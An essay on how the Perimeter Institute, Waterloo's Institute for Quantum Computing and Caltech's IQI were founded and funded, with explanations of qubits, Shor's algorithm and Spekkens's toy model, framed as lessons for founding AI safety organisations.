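# Dedicated institutes for quantum information, and what they suggest for founding AI safety organisations

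## Why quantum information had no home in the 1990s

Quantum information science is the study of how to use quantum physics to store, send and process information. It developed between physics, computer science, mathematics and engineering in the 1980s and 1990s, when nobody had a useful quantum computer and universities rarely hired for the subject. From the late 1990s, donors, universities and governments founded centres for it. The best known are the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics and the Institute for Quantum Computing (IQC), both in Waterloo, Canada, and the Institute for Quantum Information (IQI) at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, has also been a young field with few jobs. Philanthropists have had to decide whether it needs its own institutions, and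 of what kind, and the quantum centres are now old enough to provide evidence on those questions.

### What the field studies

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each 0 or 1. A qubit, or quantum bit, is a physical system with two distinguishable states. In an example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), an atom's low-energy state stands for 0 and its high-energy state for 1. Quantum physics also allows combinations of the two, called superpositions, which physicists write as $a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle$ with $|a|^2 + |b|^2 = 1$. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability $|a|^2$ and 1 with probability $|b|^2$, and destroys the superposition. A full description of $n$ qubits takes $2^n$ numbers like $a$ and $b$. For 300 qubits that is about $10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

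The description needs so many numbers because of entanglement, a kind of correlation with no ordinary equivalent. In the two-qubit state $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, each qubit on its own gives a random result, yet the two results always agree. *Quantum Information Science*, the report of a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in October 1999, illustrates entanglement with a "quantum book". Someone who reads the book one page at a time learns almost nothing, because nearly all of the content lies in the correlations among the pages.

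A quantum algorithm is a sequence of operations on qubits. A measurement returns only one result, so the common description of such an algorithm as trying every answer at once is misleading. The designer has to arrange the operations so that the wrong answers mostly cancel and a useful one becomes likely. A famous example is the factoring algorithm that Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found in 1994. Suppose the number to factor is 15. Dividing the successive powers of another number, say 7, by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which repeat every four steps. Half of that period is two, and the neighbours of $7^2 = 49$ are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

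Everything in that recipe is easy except finding the period. For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is usually enormous, and no known ordinary method finds it efficiently. Shor's algorithm finds it with a quantum version of the Fourier transform, the standard tool for detecting repetition. When Caltech announced IQI in 2000, it gave figures calculated by the physicist John Preskill, the institute's founding director. The best computers then took several months to factor a 130-digit number and would have taken 10 billion years to factor a 400-digit one. A quantum computer with the same clock speed would have factored the 400-digit number in about a minute. Actual quantum computers were nowhere near this capable. In 2001, one with seven qubits factored the number 15.

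The machines lag because superpositions are fragile. Engineers protect ordinary bits by keeping copies, but quantum theory forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring a qubit to check it damages that state. Quantum error correction instead spreads one qubit's information over several entangled qubits. In the simplest version, 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111, and testing whether the three qubits agree, without measuring their individual values, reveals whether one has flipped. This code makes another error, an unwanted change of sign between the two parts of the superposition, three times as likely. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, Shor (2022) describes how he nested it with a second code that corrects sign errors, producing a nine-qubit code that corrects both kinds. The committee compares a suitably encoded quantum state to a book that loses no information when someone tears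 out a page.

### A field spread over other people's departments

Charles Bennett recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Cryptography Pioneers Win Turing Award* (2026) that quantum information was "nobody's day job" in the early 1980s. Bennett was a physicist at IBM, and his collaborator Gilles Brassard taught computer science in Montreal. They visited each other when they could, and together they invented quantum key distribution, in which two people create a shared secret key by exchanging photons and can tell if anyone has eavesdropped.

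Bennett and Brassard had great trouble publishing their work on quantum cryptography. Brassard (2005), in *Brief History of Quantum Cryptography*, traces the idea to Stephen Wiesner, who devised banknotes that quantum physics would make impossible to forge. An information theory journal rejected Wiesner's paper, and Brassard guesses that its referees probably could not follow a physicist's language. In 1982 STOC, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, turned down an early paper by Bennett and Brassard, which finally appeared as Bennett and Brassard (2014). Their key distribution protocol reached print in 1984 only because a friend invited Brassard to speak on any subject he liked at a conference in Bangalore. Physicists began to pay attention after the pair built a prototype in 1989, with no special budget, that worked over 32.5 centimetres. Brassard thinks it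 mattered far more that Artur Ekert, then a young physicist at Oxford, reinvented key distribution in a different form and published it in *Physical Review Letters*, a journal that physicists read.

The STOC 1994 committee rejected the paper that led to Shor's algorithm. In it, Daniel Simon described an artificial problem that a quantum computer could solve far faster than an ordinary one. Shor sat on the committee. In Zierler's *Peter Shor on the genesis of Shor’s algorithm* (2025), he recalled a reluctance to accept another of "these crazy quantum computing papers" and regretted not fighting for Simon's. In his own memoir, however, he says he did argue for it.

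Every successful field has stories like these, and they prove little on their own, but the evidence on jobs is better. The 1999 committee reported that students could not tell which department to join, that universities hesitated to hire people who did not fit the departmental structure, and that good young researchers often left after their doctorates for lack of stable funding. The committee also thought that peer review at funding agencies tended to favour incremental work in established areas. Its members were leaders of the field asking for money, so they had reason to overstate the problem. But a decade later, the *Report of the Workshop on Quantum Information Science* (2009), from another group that wanted a national programme, described American hiring committees that still struggled to compare quantum candidates with mainstream ones, and able researchers who left for Canada, Europe,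 Asia, Australia and Israel. Aram Harrow, an MIT physicist who entered the field as a student in 2000, said in *Quantum Computing @ MIT* (2020) that academic jobs had multiplied only "very recently".

Researchers in quantum information were scattered across many employers. *Theory of Quantum Computing and Communication*, the report of an NSF workshop in January 2002, lists 23 participants, including Shor, Bennett and several of the best theorists of the next generation. No more than two participants had the same employer, and five worked in the corporate laboratories of IBM, AT&T and NEC.

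It is less clear that scattering researchers across departments slowed discovery. The 1999 committee itself credited the most spectacular advances to individual "zealots" who worked without dedicated support and sometimes against discouragement. Shor knew about error-correcting codes because he worked in the mathematics centre at Bell Labs. The physicist David Wineland and his group at NIST already had usable qubits because they were building atomic clocks. Moving both men to a quantum institute in 1990 would not obviously have produced either result sooner. The scattering mainly hurt younger people, who could do excellent work in the subject and then find no department that wanted it.

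### What Shor's algorithm changed

Much of the encryption that protects digital communication relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so Shor's result gave outsiders a reason to care. In April 1994 Shor gave a Tuesday talk at Bell Labs on a related problem, the discrete logarithm. That weekend Umesh Vazirani, a computer scientist at Berkeley, phoned Shor to say he had heard that Shor could factor large numbers. The rumour misreported the talk, but Shor had solved factoring since giving it. By August Ekert was explaining the algorithm to atomic physicists in Boulder, Colorado, and NIST was holding a workshop on quantum computing in Maryland. According to *The Birth of Quantum Computing* (2021), a scholarly history, NIST had a working two-qubit circuit by July 1995.

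Many good physicists thought quantum computing was hopeless. Without error correction, a computation of a billion steps needs each step to be accurate to about one part in a billion. Preskill (2021), in *Quantum computing 40 years later*, quotes two sceptics, Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who called quantum computing the computer scientist's dream and "the experimenter's nightmare". By the end of 1996 theorists had shown that a large machine could work in principle, provided that errors were rare enough and not too strongly correlated. This mattered a lot to anyone thinking of paying for an institute, because a goal that in 1994 might have been physically impossible was by 1997 a very hard engineering problem with a theoretical route to a solution.

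Military and intelligence agencies were the first to support quantum information research. In Zierler's *John Preskill* (2021), an oral history, Preskill recalled that the US defence agencies took an immediate interest because of code-breaking and became the field's early supporters. According to MeriTalk, Gil Herrera, research director of the National Security Agency (NSA), claimed that his agency had funded "hundreds if not thousands" of doctoral students in quantum and related fields since the 1990s. His estimate is loose and he has an interest in the claim, but TIME also credits the NSA and the Defense Department with sustaining the field. *A Re-evaluation of Shor's Algorithm* quotes researchers who had already written that an efficient factoring algorithm would be a good way of "pumping funding" into quantum computing. They said that Shor found one within hours of their sending off the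 final version.

The historian Susannah Glickman puts less weight on the algorithm alone. According to Crease's summary of her dissertation in *Why was so much spent on quantum computers before they even existed?*, advocates of quantum computing borrowed a story that had already worked for semiconductors, that technology follows a natural course and a nation that fails to invest falls behind. This story, together with large promises about future uses, helped persuade officials to pay for machines that did not exist. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since advocates could cite factoring as a specific threat.

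The newly funded work needed people who understood both computational complexity and the physics of trapped atoms, and conventional departments trained few of them. The funding was also lopsided. The 1999 committee judged that the United States, largely through the NSA, led the effort to build a large quantum computer but lagged far behind Europe on the broader foundations of the subject. Young theorists with no interest in codebreaking still had few places to work.

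### What an institute can buy

Preskill was a particle theorist until the mid-1990s and had never needed to think much about raising money. Then he and his colleagues won a grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and he used part of it to bring a little-known Russian theorist, Alexei Kitaev, to Caltech as a salaried visitor. He told Zierler that this was an eye-opener.

Visitor programmes, which pay outside researchers to work at an institute for days or months, are the cheapest item on the list and probably the quickest remedy for the scattering of researchers. *Caltech Establishes IQI* (Preskill, 2001) reports that IQI had received almost 40 visitors by the autumn of 2001. Such a hub can matter a good deal to a student. *Foundations of quantum theory and quantum information applications*, a doctoral thesis, recalls meeting most of the research community during four years at the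 Centre for Quantum Computation, which Ekert led.

Postdocs, who are researchers with doctorates in temporary posts of usually one to three years, cost more. An institute can choose them without asking a department whether they count as physicists. It can also offer senior researchers time without teaching duties. Caltech later gave Kitaev a post comparable in standing to a tenured professor's, with no teaching duties, but it was funded by soft money, meaning a grant that could end. Permanent posts are the most expensive commitment because they bind an institution for decades. Some institutes share that cost through cross-appointments, in which one researcher holds positions in two institutions or departments. Buildings and laboratories are a further cost, which is unavoidable if the field needs experiments. Caltech asked NSF to fund a centre for both theory and experiment, but NSF agreed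 to fund only the theory.

An institute's source of money determines which of these it can promise. A private donor can act quickly, ignore disciplinary panels, and give an endowment, which the institute invests to cover its running costs from the returns. But the institute then depends heavily on one person's judgement and continued interest. Public grants go through review and run for fixed terms, and sometimes end early. DARPA cut its five-year award to the Caltech group after two years, when a new programme manager arrived. A university's own budget is steadier, but departments usually control the posts, which brings back the hiring problem the institute was meant to solve.

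IQI started with public money, though people often group it with the two donor-built institutes in Waterloo, which appeared within a few years of it and recruited from the same small pool of researchers. NSF gave IQI a five-year grant of about US$1 million a year from a US$90 million programme for information technology research. The Waterloo institutes started with donations from Mike Lazaridis, co-founder of the company behind the BlackBerry phone, and the Canadian and Ontario governments added public funds. Government laboratories were also starting work in the field, and NIST launched its own quantum information programme in 1999.

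| Centre | Founding date | Founder | Legal form | First funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Quantum Information Program, United States | 1999 | NIST Physics Laboratory | Programme in a government laboratory | Federal money |
| Perimeter Institute, Waterloo | 1999 | Mike Lazaridis | Independent institute | Private gift |
| IQI, Caltech | 2000 | Two Caltech divisions, with Preskill as director | University institute | NSF grant, about US$1 million a year |
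| IQC, Waterloo | 2002 | University of Waterloo, with Lazaridis | University institute | Private gifts and government money |
| Institute for Quantum Optics and Quantum Information, Vienna and Innsbruck | 2003 | Austrian Academy of Sciences | Institute of a national academy | Austrian public money |
| Centre for Quantum Technologies, Singapore | 2007 | Singapore's government and the National University of Singapore | National centre inside a university | Government grant |
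| QuTech, Delft | 2014 | Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation | Partnership | Dutch public money |

Behind these choices lie rival views of what a homeless field needs:

- A donor should found an independent institute, a research body with its own legal identity and budget outside any university, so that no department can block its appointments. Perimeter is the main example.
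- A donor should build inside a university, as at IQC, because students, laboratories and ordinary professorships are already there.
- A small grant is enough if it pays for a few very good postdocs and leaves them free, since they will carry the subject to other universities when they go. This is the case for IQI.
- Governments should concentrate people and equipment in national centres, because serious experiments outgrow what a single professor can run; *Harnessing the Power of the Second Quantum Revolution* (2020) lists national or regional programmes in Britain, the European Union and China.
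- Existing departments will do, given grants to individuals and thematic programmes, gatherings of weeks or months on one subject after which everyone goes home. The 1999 committee leaned this way: it expected "small science" to be more productive than large centres, though it did not rule centres out.

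## The view that a donor should found an independent institute: Perimeter

Mike Lazaridis was introduced to quantum physics as an engineering student at the University of Waterloo, in an optional evening course on great physics papers. The lecturer, Lynn Watt, presented Alain Aspect's 1982 experiment on entangled particles, and Lazaridis told Perimeter Institute that the class at first struggled to believe what it implied. He left university without a degree and co-founded Research In Motion (RIM), which made the BlackBerry. By 1999 he could afford to pay for an institute of theoretical physics.

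Lazaridis had money but no plan. Howard Burton, who had just finished a doctorate in physics, was sending his CV to company executives. His covering letter ended "Please help save me from a lucrative career on Wall Street," according to CERN Courier's *First Principles, The Crazy Business of Doing Serious Science* (2010), a review of his memoir. Lazaridis took him to an Italian restaurant and, according to *Outside the box* in Maclean's, wrote a salary on a napkin while Burton still had no idea what the job was. Burton's first task was to work out how to build such an institute if the money were there. He code-named his plan "Perimeter".

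Sources disagree about whether Perimeter was founded in 1999 or 2000, mostly because they count different events as the founding. Perimeter Institute's *PI Overview* (2008) has the fullest chronology. Lazaridis hired Burton in August 1999, and the institute gained a board and became a legal entity that autumn. The public launch, with Lazaridis's commitment of C$100 million, followed on 23 October 2000, and research began in October 2001 with nine scientists. Lazaridis made his pledge in RIM shares, and it was about a third of his net worth, according to *Timeline*, a page from his own investment firm, Quantum Valley Investments. Two other RIM executives, Doug Fregin and Jim Balsillie, gave C$10 million each.

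### Burton's design

Burton spent the winter and spring of 2000 visiting research centres, including the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He and the board concluded that Perimeter should be independent, pursue "foundational, non-directed research", keep its own resident scientists, have a flat hierarchy and build a strong public presence.

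The founders wanted independence mainly for flexibility in hiring and hosting visitors. Maclean's adds that Perimeter refused the nearby University of Waterloo a formal relationship. But the founders also worried that an institute that awards no degrees would have no students of its own, and they thought students and young researchers were essential to its atmosphere. They therefore started by recruiting senior people who could be offered cross-appointments at local universities, and arranged for graduate students from Canadian universities to spend time in the building.

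Santa Barbara was known for thematic programmes, but Perimeter chose permanent residents and treated workshops as a supplement. Its flat hierarchy came from a belief that many of the great advances in theoretical physics have come from young people, and that the young should therefore have as much freedom as possible. In 2004, according to a Toronto Star article that Perimeter Institute reprinted, the nine long-term researchers had renewable contracts of five to seven years and had to approve any recommendation to the board to hire another. One of them, the quantum gravity specialist Lee Smolin, told the newspaper that they were "not interested in me-too science".

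The people Burton met had a good deal of influence on the choice of fields. His memoir, *First Principles*, describes a tour of eminent theorists. According to *Not crazy enough*, a critical review of the book in Physics World, conversations with figures such as Chris Isham in London and Roger Penrose in Oxford made quantum gravity and quantum foundations essential. Quantum gravity is the attempt to reconcile quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and quantum foundations is research on what quantum theory implies about the world and why it has the form it has. Burton added quantum information after meeting Artur Ekert, and seems to have regarded it as a practical balance to the more esoteric subjects. The choice was lucky as well as perceptive. Ekert also recommended Michele Mosca, who was already building a quantum computing group at the University of Waterloo, and Burton approached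 Raymond Laflamme at Los Alamos.

### The case for leaving researchers alone

The argument for Perimeter's way of working is that theorists need little more than time, a blackboard and people worth arguing with, and universities use up the time with teaching and grant applications. Applying for grants also pushes researchers towards problems that a review panel will like. Postdocs often have the least freedom, since their salary usually comes from a professor's grant and they work on the professor's project. Perimeter pays its postdocs itself and lets them choose their own problems. In 2008 they typically stayed three to five years, which is long enough to try something that might fail.

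*Evaluations of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics* (2021), by ISED, the Canadian federal innovation department that helps fund Perimeter, reports that teaching and compulsory grant writing were "minimal" and that postdocs had full autonomy over their research. Perimeter had four postdocs when research began in 2001 and 44 in October 2008. By 2019–20 it had 84, up from 59 in 2016–17, which made the group one of the largest of its kind in the world.

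Robert Spekkens, an early postdoc in quantum foundations, told Perimeter Institute that postdocs attended the administrative meetings and helped decide what the institute would become. Carlo Rovelli, a quantum gravity theorist who turned down a post but visited often, called it a space "free and not controlled by powerful universities". These fond recollections come from an anniversary series, so they probably leave out the duller parts.

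The evidence that autonomy itself attracted people is weaker than the argument suggests. In ISED's survey of Perimeter faculty, which 31 people completed, 90% named the cross-disciplinary environment among their reasons for joining. ISED also cautioned that many of its interviewees helped to run the institute or benefited from it. Freedom may matter most when researchers have interesting colleagues around them. Fotini Markopoulou, who arrived to work on quantum gravity, told the Toronto Star that she had started to combine it with quantum foundations because Perimeter kept inviting visitors who worked on foundations. According to Perimeter Institute's *Our story*, Patrick Hayden and John Preskill were visitors sharing an office there when they worked out a now famous result on how quickly information could escape from a black hole.

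### A home for quantum foundations

It was harder to make a career in quantum foundations than in quantum information. Most interpretations of quantum mechanics make the same predictions, so many physicists regarded the subject as philosophy, or as something to take up after getting tenure. Aspect has recalled that when he described his planned experiment to John Bell, whose theoretical work inspired it, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent position.

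Spekkens finished his doctorate in Toronto around 2001 and wondered whether he had reached a dead end. Few places were hiring young people to study quantum foundations, and he had done some work in quantum information hoping to make a living from it. Mosca introduced him to Perimeter, where he took a postdoc. He left for a fellowship at Cambridge and returned as faculty in 2008. Lucien Hardy, Perimeter's first faculty member in foundations, had a long-term fellowship at Oxford and did not intend to move until Mosca persuaded him to visit. He joined in 2002. By October 2008 the institute had six postdocs in foundations. Its long-term visitors had included Chris Fuchs, who holds that quantum states express an observer's personal beliefs, and Antony Valentini, who defends a theory in which particles always have definite positions. In 2006 a review committee for NSERC, Canada's main funder of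 natural science, wrote that the group had "rapidly become a reference" in a small field. Perimeter claims in its timeline that by 2009 the group was the largest and most diverse of its kind in the world.

### Spekkens's toy model

Spekkens did his best-known early work as a postdoc at Perimeter. In *Evidence for the epistemic view of quantum states* (2007), he asked how much of quantum physics would appear in a classical world where people could never know more than half of what there is to know about any system.

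The simplest system in his model is always in one of four states, numbered 1 to 4. Identifying the state would take two yes-or-no answers, but the rule allows only one, so the most anyone can know is that the state belongs to some pair, such as {1,2}. The six possible pairs correspond to six standard states of a qubit. The pairs {1,2} and {3,4} correspond to 0 and 1, and the other four behave like equal superpositions of them.

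Suppose someone knows that the system is in {1,2} and asks whether it is in {1,3} or {2,4}. The answer is unpredictable. If it is {1,3}, the two facts imply that the state was 1, which is more than the rule allows. The measurement must therefore disturb the system, leaving it in 1 or 3 at random. If someone now asks again whether it is in {1,2} or {3,4}, the answer is random, as it is for the corresponding measurements on a qubit.

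Other quantum effects follow. The pairs {1,2} and {1,3} overlap, so no measurement can reliably tell them apart, and no machine can copy an unknown pair. With two systems, a person can use up the permitted knowledge by learning that both are in the same numbered state, while knowing nothing about either one separately. This resembles entanglement and is enough for a version of quantum teleportation, which transfers an unknown state using shared entanglement and an ordinary message.

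Spekkens concluded that many supposedly mysterious quantum effects are what one would expect if a quantum state describes someone's incomplete knowledge. His model cannot reproduce the correlations that Aspect measured, so the really strange part of quantum theory must lie in those correlations or close to them. But in 2012 Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph proved that a quantum state cannot merely be incomplete knowledge of some underlying reality if separately prepared systems have independent underlying states. Defenders of Spekkens's view have to reject either that assumption or the usual picture of an underlying reality.

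### Quantum correlations and causes

A game shows what the toy model leaves out. Two players in separate rooms each receive a random bit, and each replies with a bit. They win if their replies match, except when both received a 1, in which case they win if the replies differ. If the players only agree on a plan beforehand, they can win at most 75% of rounds on average, but if they also share entangled qubits, they can win about 85%.

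In *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* (2015), Christopher Wood, a student at IQC, and Spekkens treated this as a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that infers causes from patterns in data. Causal inference relies on the principle that if two quantities are independent, this should follow from the arrangement of causes rather than from a coincidence. A drug might raise blood pressure by one route and lower it by exactly the same amount by another, but a statistician who saw no overall effect would normally conclude that the drug did nothing.

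In the game, neither player's reply reveals anything about the bit the other received. If it did, the players could send messages faster than light. In the natural causal picture, the replies share a common cause, the plan, and each also depends on the player's own bit, but this allows a score of at most 75%. Adding a hidden influence from one player's bit to the other's reply can raise the score to 85%, but the strengths of the influences must then cancel exactly so that no message gets through. Wood and Spekkens showed that every explanation in terms of ordinary causes requires such a coincidence, even if influences can travel faster than light or backwards in time.

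One response is to keep the arrows of cause and effect and change the probability theory. An experiment at IQC showed that this could have practical consequences. Ordinarily, we can't tell from a correlation between A and B whether A influenced B or a third thing influenced both. In *A quantum advantage for inferring causal structure* (2015), Katja Ried, Spekkens and colleagues showed that with qubits we sometimes can. The three standard measurements on a qubit are called X, Y and Z. If one qubit travels undisturbed from A to B, and the experimenter makes the same measurement at both places, the results agree for all three. If A and B instead hold the two halves of the entangled state $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, the results agree for X and Z and disagree for Y. No entangled pair can agree on all three. The experimenter can therefore tell the two cases apart by measuring, without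 choosing which state to send.

Methods from this work also apply to ordinary data. Suppose three people, A, B and C, have no common source of random numbers, but each pair shares a private one. Can all three always give the same random answer? *The inflation technique for causal inference with latent variables* (2019), by Elie Wolfe, Spekkens and Tobias Fritz, presents a general way to answer such questions. Suppose the three can do it. If we replace the source that A and C share with two separate copies, one for each of them, nothing changes for A and B as a pair, or for B and C, so each of those pairs still always agrees. A and C must then always agree too. But they no longer share any source, so they can agree only by luck. The three therefore cannot always give the same random answer. Perimeter started a research initiative on quantum causal inference in 2020, and ISED reported that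 a large insurance company had shown interest in possible applications.

### Did it help quantum computing?

It helped the theory modestly. Error-correcting codes protect some operations on qubits much more easily than others. The easier ones, called stabiliser operations, are close to what Spekkens's toy model can imitate, and an ordinary computer can simulate them efficiently. A quantum computer needs specially prepared "magic" states to reach its full power. In *Contextuality supplies the 'magic' for quantum computation* (2014), Mark Howard and colleagues found that magic states must have a property called contextuality. Roughly, this means that their measurement results cannot all have existed in advance, independently of what else the experimenter measures. The toy model lacks contextuality. The proof covers systems with an odd prime number of levels, and qubits, which have two, turned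 out to be more complicated.

Most of that team had links to IQC, and the idea of contextuality dates from the 1960s, so Perimeter deserves only part of the credit. Its claim to credit is more direct in cryptography. In 2005 Hardy, Barrett and Adrian Kent showed that two people could in principle produce a secret key even if quantum theory were wrong, as long as signals cannot travel faster than light. Their scheme was far too inefficient to use, but it helped start a line of research on cryptography with untrusted equipment. The foundations group has not produced a better qubit or a major new algorithm, but Perimeter did not hire it to do so.

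Perimeter's work on quantum foundations is probably the best example of an independent institute doing what others would not. Universities and governments soon began to hire in quantum information, but nobody else was likely to assemble half a dozen postdocs to ask why quantum theory has the form it has. Spekkens said that his own career might well have gone differently without Perimeter.

### Direction, balance and the donor

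The Physics World reviewer, an Imperial College London physicist, did not think Perimeter's freedom had produced anything special. He called the quantum computing appointments "inspired" but was much less convinced by those in other fields. After ten years, he wrote, Perimeter was a well-funded centre of the usual kind, with good research groups and excellent publicity, and he saw little that one of Germany's Max Planck institutes could not have done. He worked in a field close to quantum computing and says Ekert was his student, so he may have been better placed to see the merits of those appointments than of the others.

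The NSERC committee had reached the opposite verdict in 2006, attributing "a number of major research achievements" directly to Perimeter's existence. But Perimeter chose which of the committee's findings to reprint, and reviewers tend to be generous after spending a few days with impressive people. Citation comparisons, discussed later, are a better test. The reviewer's complaint about autonomy is partly right. Perimeter leaves its researchers alone once they arrive, but it influences the direction of research by choosing whom to hire. It later gave more direction, and by 2021 it had eight research initiatives on chosen subjects.

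The balance of fields is easier to check because Perimeter Institute listed its scientists by subject in October 2008. Associate faculty generally share their time with a university.

| Main field | Full-time faculty | Associate faculty | Postdocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum gravity | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| String theory | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Quantum information | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Cosmology | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Quantum foundations | 1 | 0 | 6 |
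| Particle physics | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| More than one field | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Quantum information had only one of the nine full-time faculty members, Daniel Gottesman, and fewer than a fifth of the postdocs. If the reviewer was right about which field had done best, Perimeter had invested rather little in it. However, IQC was a few minutes away and employed four of the five associates. Perimeter's success in quantum information therefore depended heavily on a university, which weakens it as an example of what an independent institute can do alone.

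According to the Toronto Star, Canada's finance department opposed federal grants to Perimeter because they would let wealthy donors set national research priorities. Tom Brzustowski, the head of NSERC, thought this was the kind of precedent to encourage, and Perimeter got the grants.

Burton left in May 2007 on very short notice, when the board, chaired by Lazaridis, did not renew his contract. He suggested to Maclean's that he had lost the job because of his forthcoming memoir. Perimeter's spokesman denied any connection and said that Burton "was not dismissed". Outsiders cannot settle this, but the episode shows a weakness of Perimeter's independence, which protected it from university departments but also meant that no university stood between the director and the board. The institute did well afterwards. Robert Myers, a string theorist and founding faculty member, ran its science in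 the interim, and in 2008 Lazaridis gave another C$50 million and led the search that recruited the cosmologist Neil Turok.

### Perimeter since 2008

Turok directed Perimeter until 2019. The institute started a master's programme in 2009 and more than doubled its building in 2011. Its work also moved closer to observation. Its researchers helped analyse data from the Event Horizon Telescope, which produced the first picture of a black hole, and wrote software for a Canadian radio telescope that detects brief bursts from distant space. Myers succeeded Turok and served a five-year term as director. In 2021 Michael Serbinis took over as chair of the board.

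In November 2024 Perimeter named Marcela Carena, a particle physicist from Fermilab, as its next director. At about that time it had 25 faculty, 22 associate faculty and 70 postdocs, somewhat fewer postdocs than in 2019–20. Its recent priorities are broad. It is a lead partner in CHORD, a new radio observatory that detected its first signals in late 2025. Its researchers have also worked with IQC and international partners to simulate theories of particle physics on quantum computers, including a simplified version of the theory of quarks.

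## The view that a donor should build inside a university: Waterloo's Institute for Quantum Computing

The University of Waterloo was working on quantum computing before Perimeter had any scientists. Michele Mosca took a mathematics degree there and left for Oxford in 1995, after budget cuts had pushed many of his mentors into early retirement or jobs elsewhere. In Cloudflare TV's *Michele Mosca & Nick Sullivan*, a 2021 interview, he recalls that he first thought quantum computing was a joke. He ended up writing his doctorate on quantum algorithms. Meanwhile, Waterloo's cryptographers were setting up a research centre and wanted a colleague who understood quantum computers, which might one day break their codes. Mosca came back in 1999, and the centre gave him money for postdocs and students.

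Mosca did not want to be Waterloo's only quantum computing professor, but he could not simply hire others. A department has a limited number of professorships, so each one given to quantum computing is unavailable to another subject. He therefore began persuading mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists to offer a post if the right candidate appeared. This worked, but slowly. His own department, Combinatorics and Optimization, hired the theorist Ashwin Nayak, and by 2001, according to the University of Waterloo, Mosca had cross-appointments in physics and computer science.

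Mosca got to know Lazaridis through the Perimeter project. Lazaridis asked him why he didn't hire more people and, after Mosca explained, offered to match any money the university committed. Mosca remembers the ratio only loosely, as either two dollars for one or one for two. David Johnston, the university's president, backed the plan.

The director, Raymond Laflamme, came from Los Alamos National Laboratory. He had written his doctorate in cosmology under Stephen Hawking before moving into quantum computing. According to Perimeter Institute, when Burton first came to recruit him, Laflamme mistook Burton for an FBI agent checking on his foreign visitors and turned him away. They eventually met in a café. Laflamme agreed to join Perimeter in 2001, but he wanted to work somewhere that brought theorists and experimenters together, and Perimeter had no laboratories. Lazaridis agreed and made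 him director of a second institute, at the university.

Quantum Valley Investments credits Lazaridis with convincing the university to establish IQC, while Mosca describes a grassroots effort that Lazaridis then drove "from above". Both accounts are probably right. Mosca had willing departments but very little money, and without Lazaridis he would probably have built a research group rather than an institute. IQC officially opened on 27 November 2002 in the university's physics building, with Laflamme as executive director and Mosca as his deputy.

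### Why the founders wanted laboratories

A famous computer scientist had warned Mosca that he would throw his life away on quantum computing. Mathematicians talked about matrices, the man said, physicists played in their laboratories, and nothing connected the two. Mosca set out to connect them by working with Jonathan Jones, an Oxford chemist who worked on nuclear magnetic resonance. The technique relies on some atomic nuclei behaving like tiny magnets. In a strong magnetic field, such a nucleus can represent 0 or 1 by its orientation, and radio pulses can flip it or put it into a superposition.

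Mosca's algorithm called for a standard operation, the Hadamard gate, which turns $|0\rangle$ into $(|0\rangle + |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ and $|1\rangle$ into $(|0\rangle - |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. With a single pulse, Jones could produce the same effect on $|0\rangle$, but the pulse turned $|1\rangle$ into $-(|0\rangle - |1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. Reproducing the Hadamard gate exactly would have introduced more errors, so Mosca rewrote the algorithm to suit the pulse. They ran it on molecules of cytosine, one of the building blocks of DNA, in one of the first demonstrations of a quantum algorithm. Neither man could have done this alone, and Mosca needed a physicist friend to explain half of what Jones said.

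Laflamme had also worked on both sides. The University of Waterloo's *Waterloo mourns the loss of Dr. Raymond Laflamme* singles out his work on computing with light. Photons make good qubits because they travel a long way undisturbed, but for the same reason they barely affect one another, and a computer needs operations in which one qubit changes another. Laflamme and colleagues showed that measurement could replace this interaction. The experimenter sends the photons and some extra ones through mirrors and beam splitters, then detects the extras. When the detectors give the right reading, the remaining photons are in the state they would have reached by interacting.

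Laflamme later said that much of his early job at IQC was salesmanship, since many people doubted that anyone could build a quantum computer. In 2005 he led work on a 12-qubit processor, then the largest in the world. Such prototypes helped persuade sceptics but did not lead directly to useful machines, and Mosca now advises people to stop making such demonstrations.

### The first gift

Lazaridis's first gift to IQC was C$3 million, though it is sometimes given as C$33.3 million. Both figures come from his investment firm, Quantum Valley Investments. Its timeline records a donation of C$3 million in 2002, which two public bodies matched, and another of C$30.3 million in 2004. The firm's *History* adds the two together and calls the total an "initial donation". Lazaridis had started by offering to match the university's money, but the university went on to use his C$33.3 million to obtain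 about twice as much from other sources, which made C$100 million available to IQC.

### How professors belong to two places

A physicist at IQC is a professor in Waterloo's physics department who also belongs to the institute. The department appoints the professor, decides on promotion and tenure, and carries out annual assessments. Members of IQC are elected for five years, after which the institute considers renewing their membership. The federal government's evaluation of IQC describes this arrangement (Industry Canada, 2013). Because the department is the employer, IQC can let a membership lapse without the professor losing the university job. By 2013 its members came from six departments: physics, chemistry, computer science, electrical engineering and two in mathematics.

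Students also belong to both IQC and a department. IQC and the university started a joint graduate programme in quantum information in 2009–10. Its students meet the requirements of an ordinary faculty and take additional courses in subjects such as quantum algorithms and nanoelectronics. The programme received 104 applications in its first year and about 120 a year for the next few years, and it admitted 20 to 25 students annually. Ten years before it began, the NSF's committee had reported that students of quantum information could not tell which department to join. At Waterloo they still had to choose one, but the choice mattered less because professors with cross-appointments can supervise students from outside their own departments (Institute for Quantum Computing, *Annual Report*, 2024).

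People at IQC also share laboratories, attend seminars and take part in some organised socialising. According to Entrevestor, Laflamme introduced tea every day at four o'clock, a habit he picked up at Cambridge.

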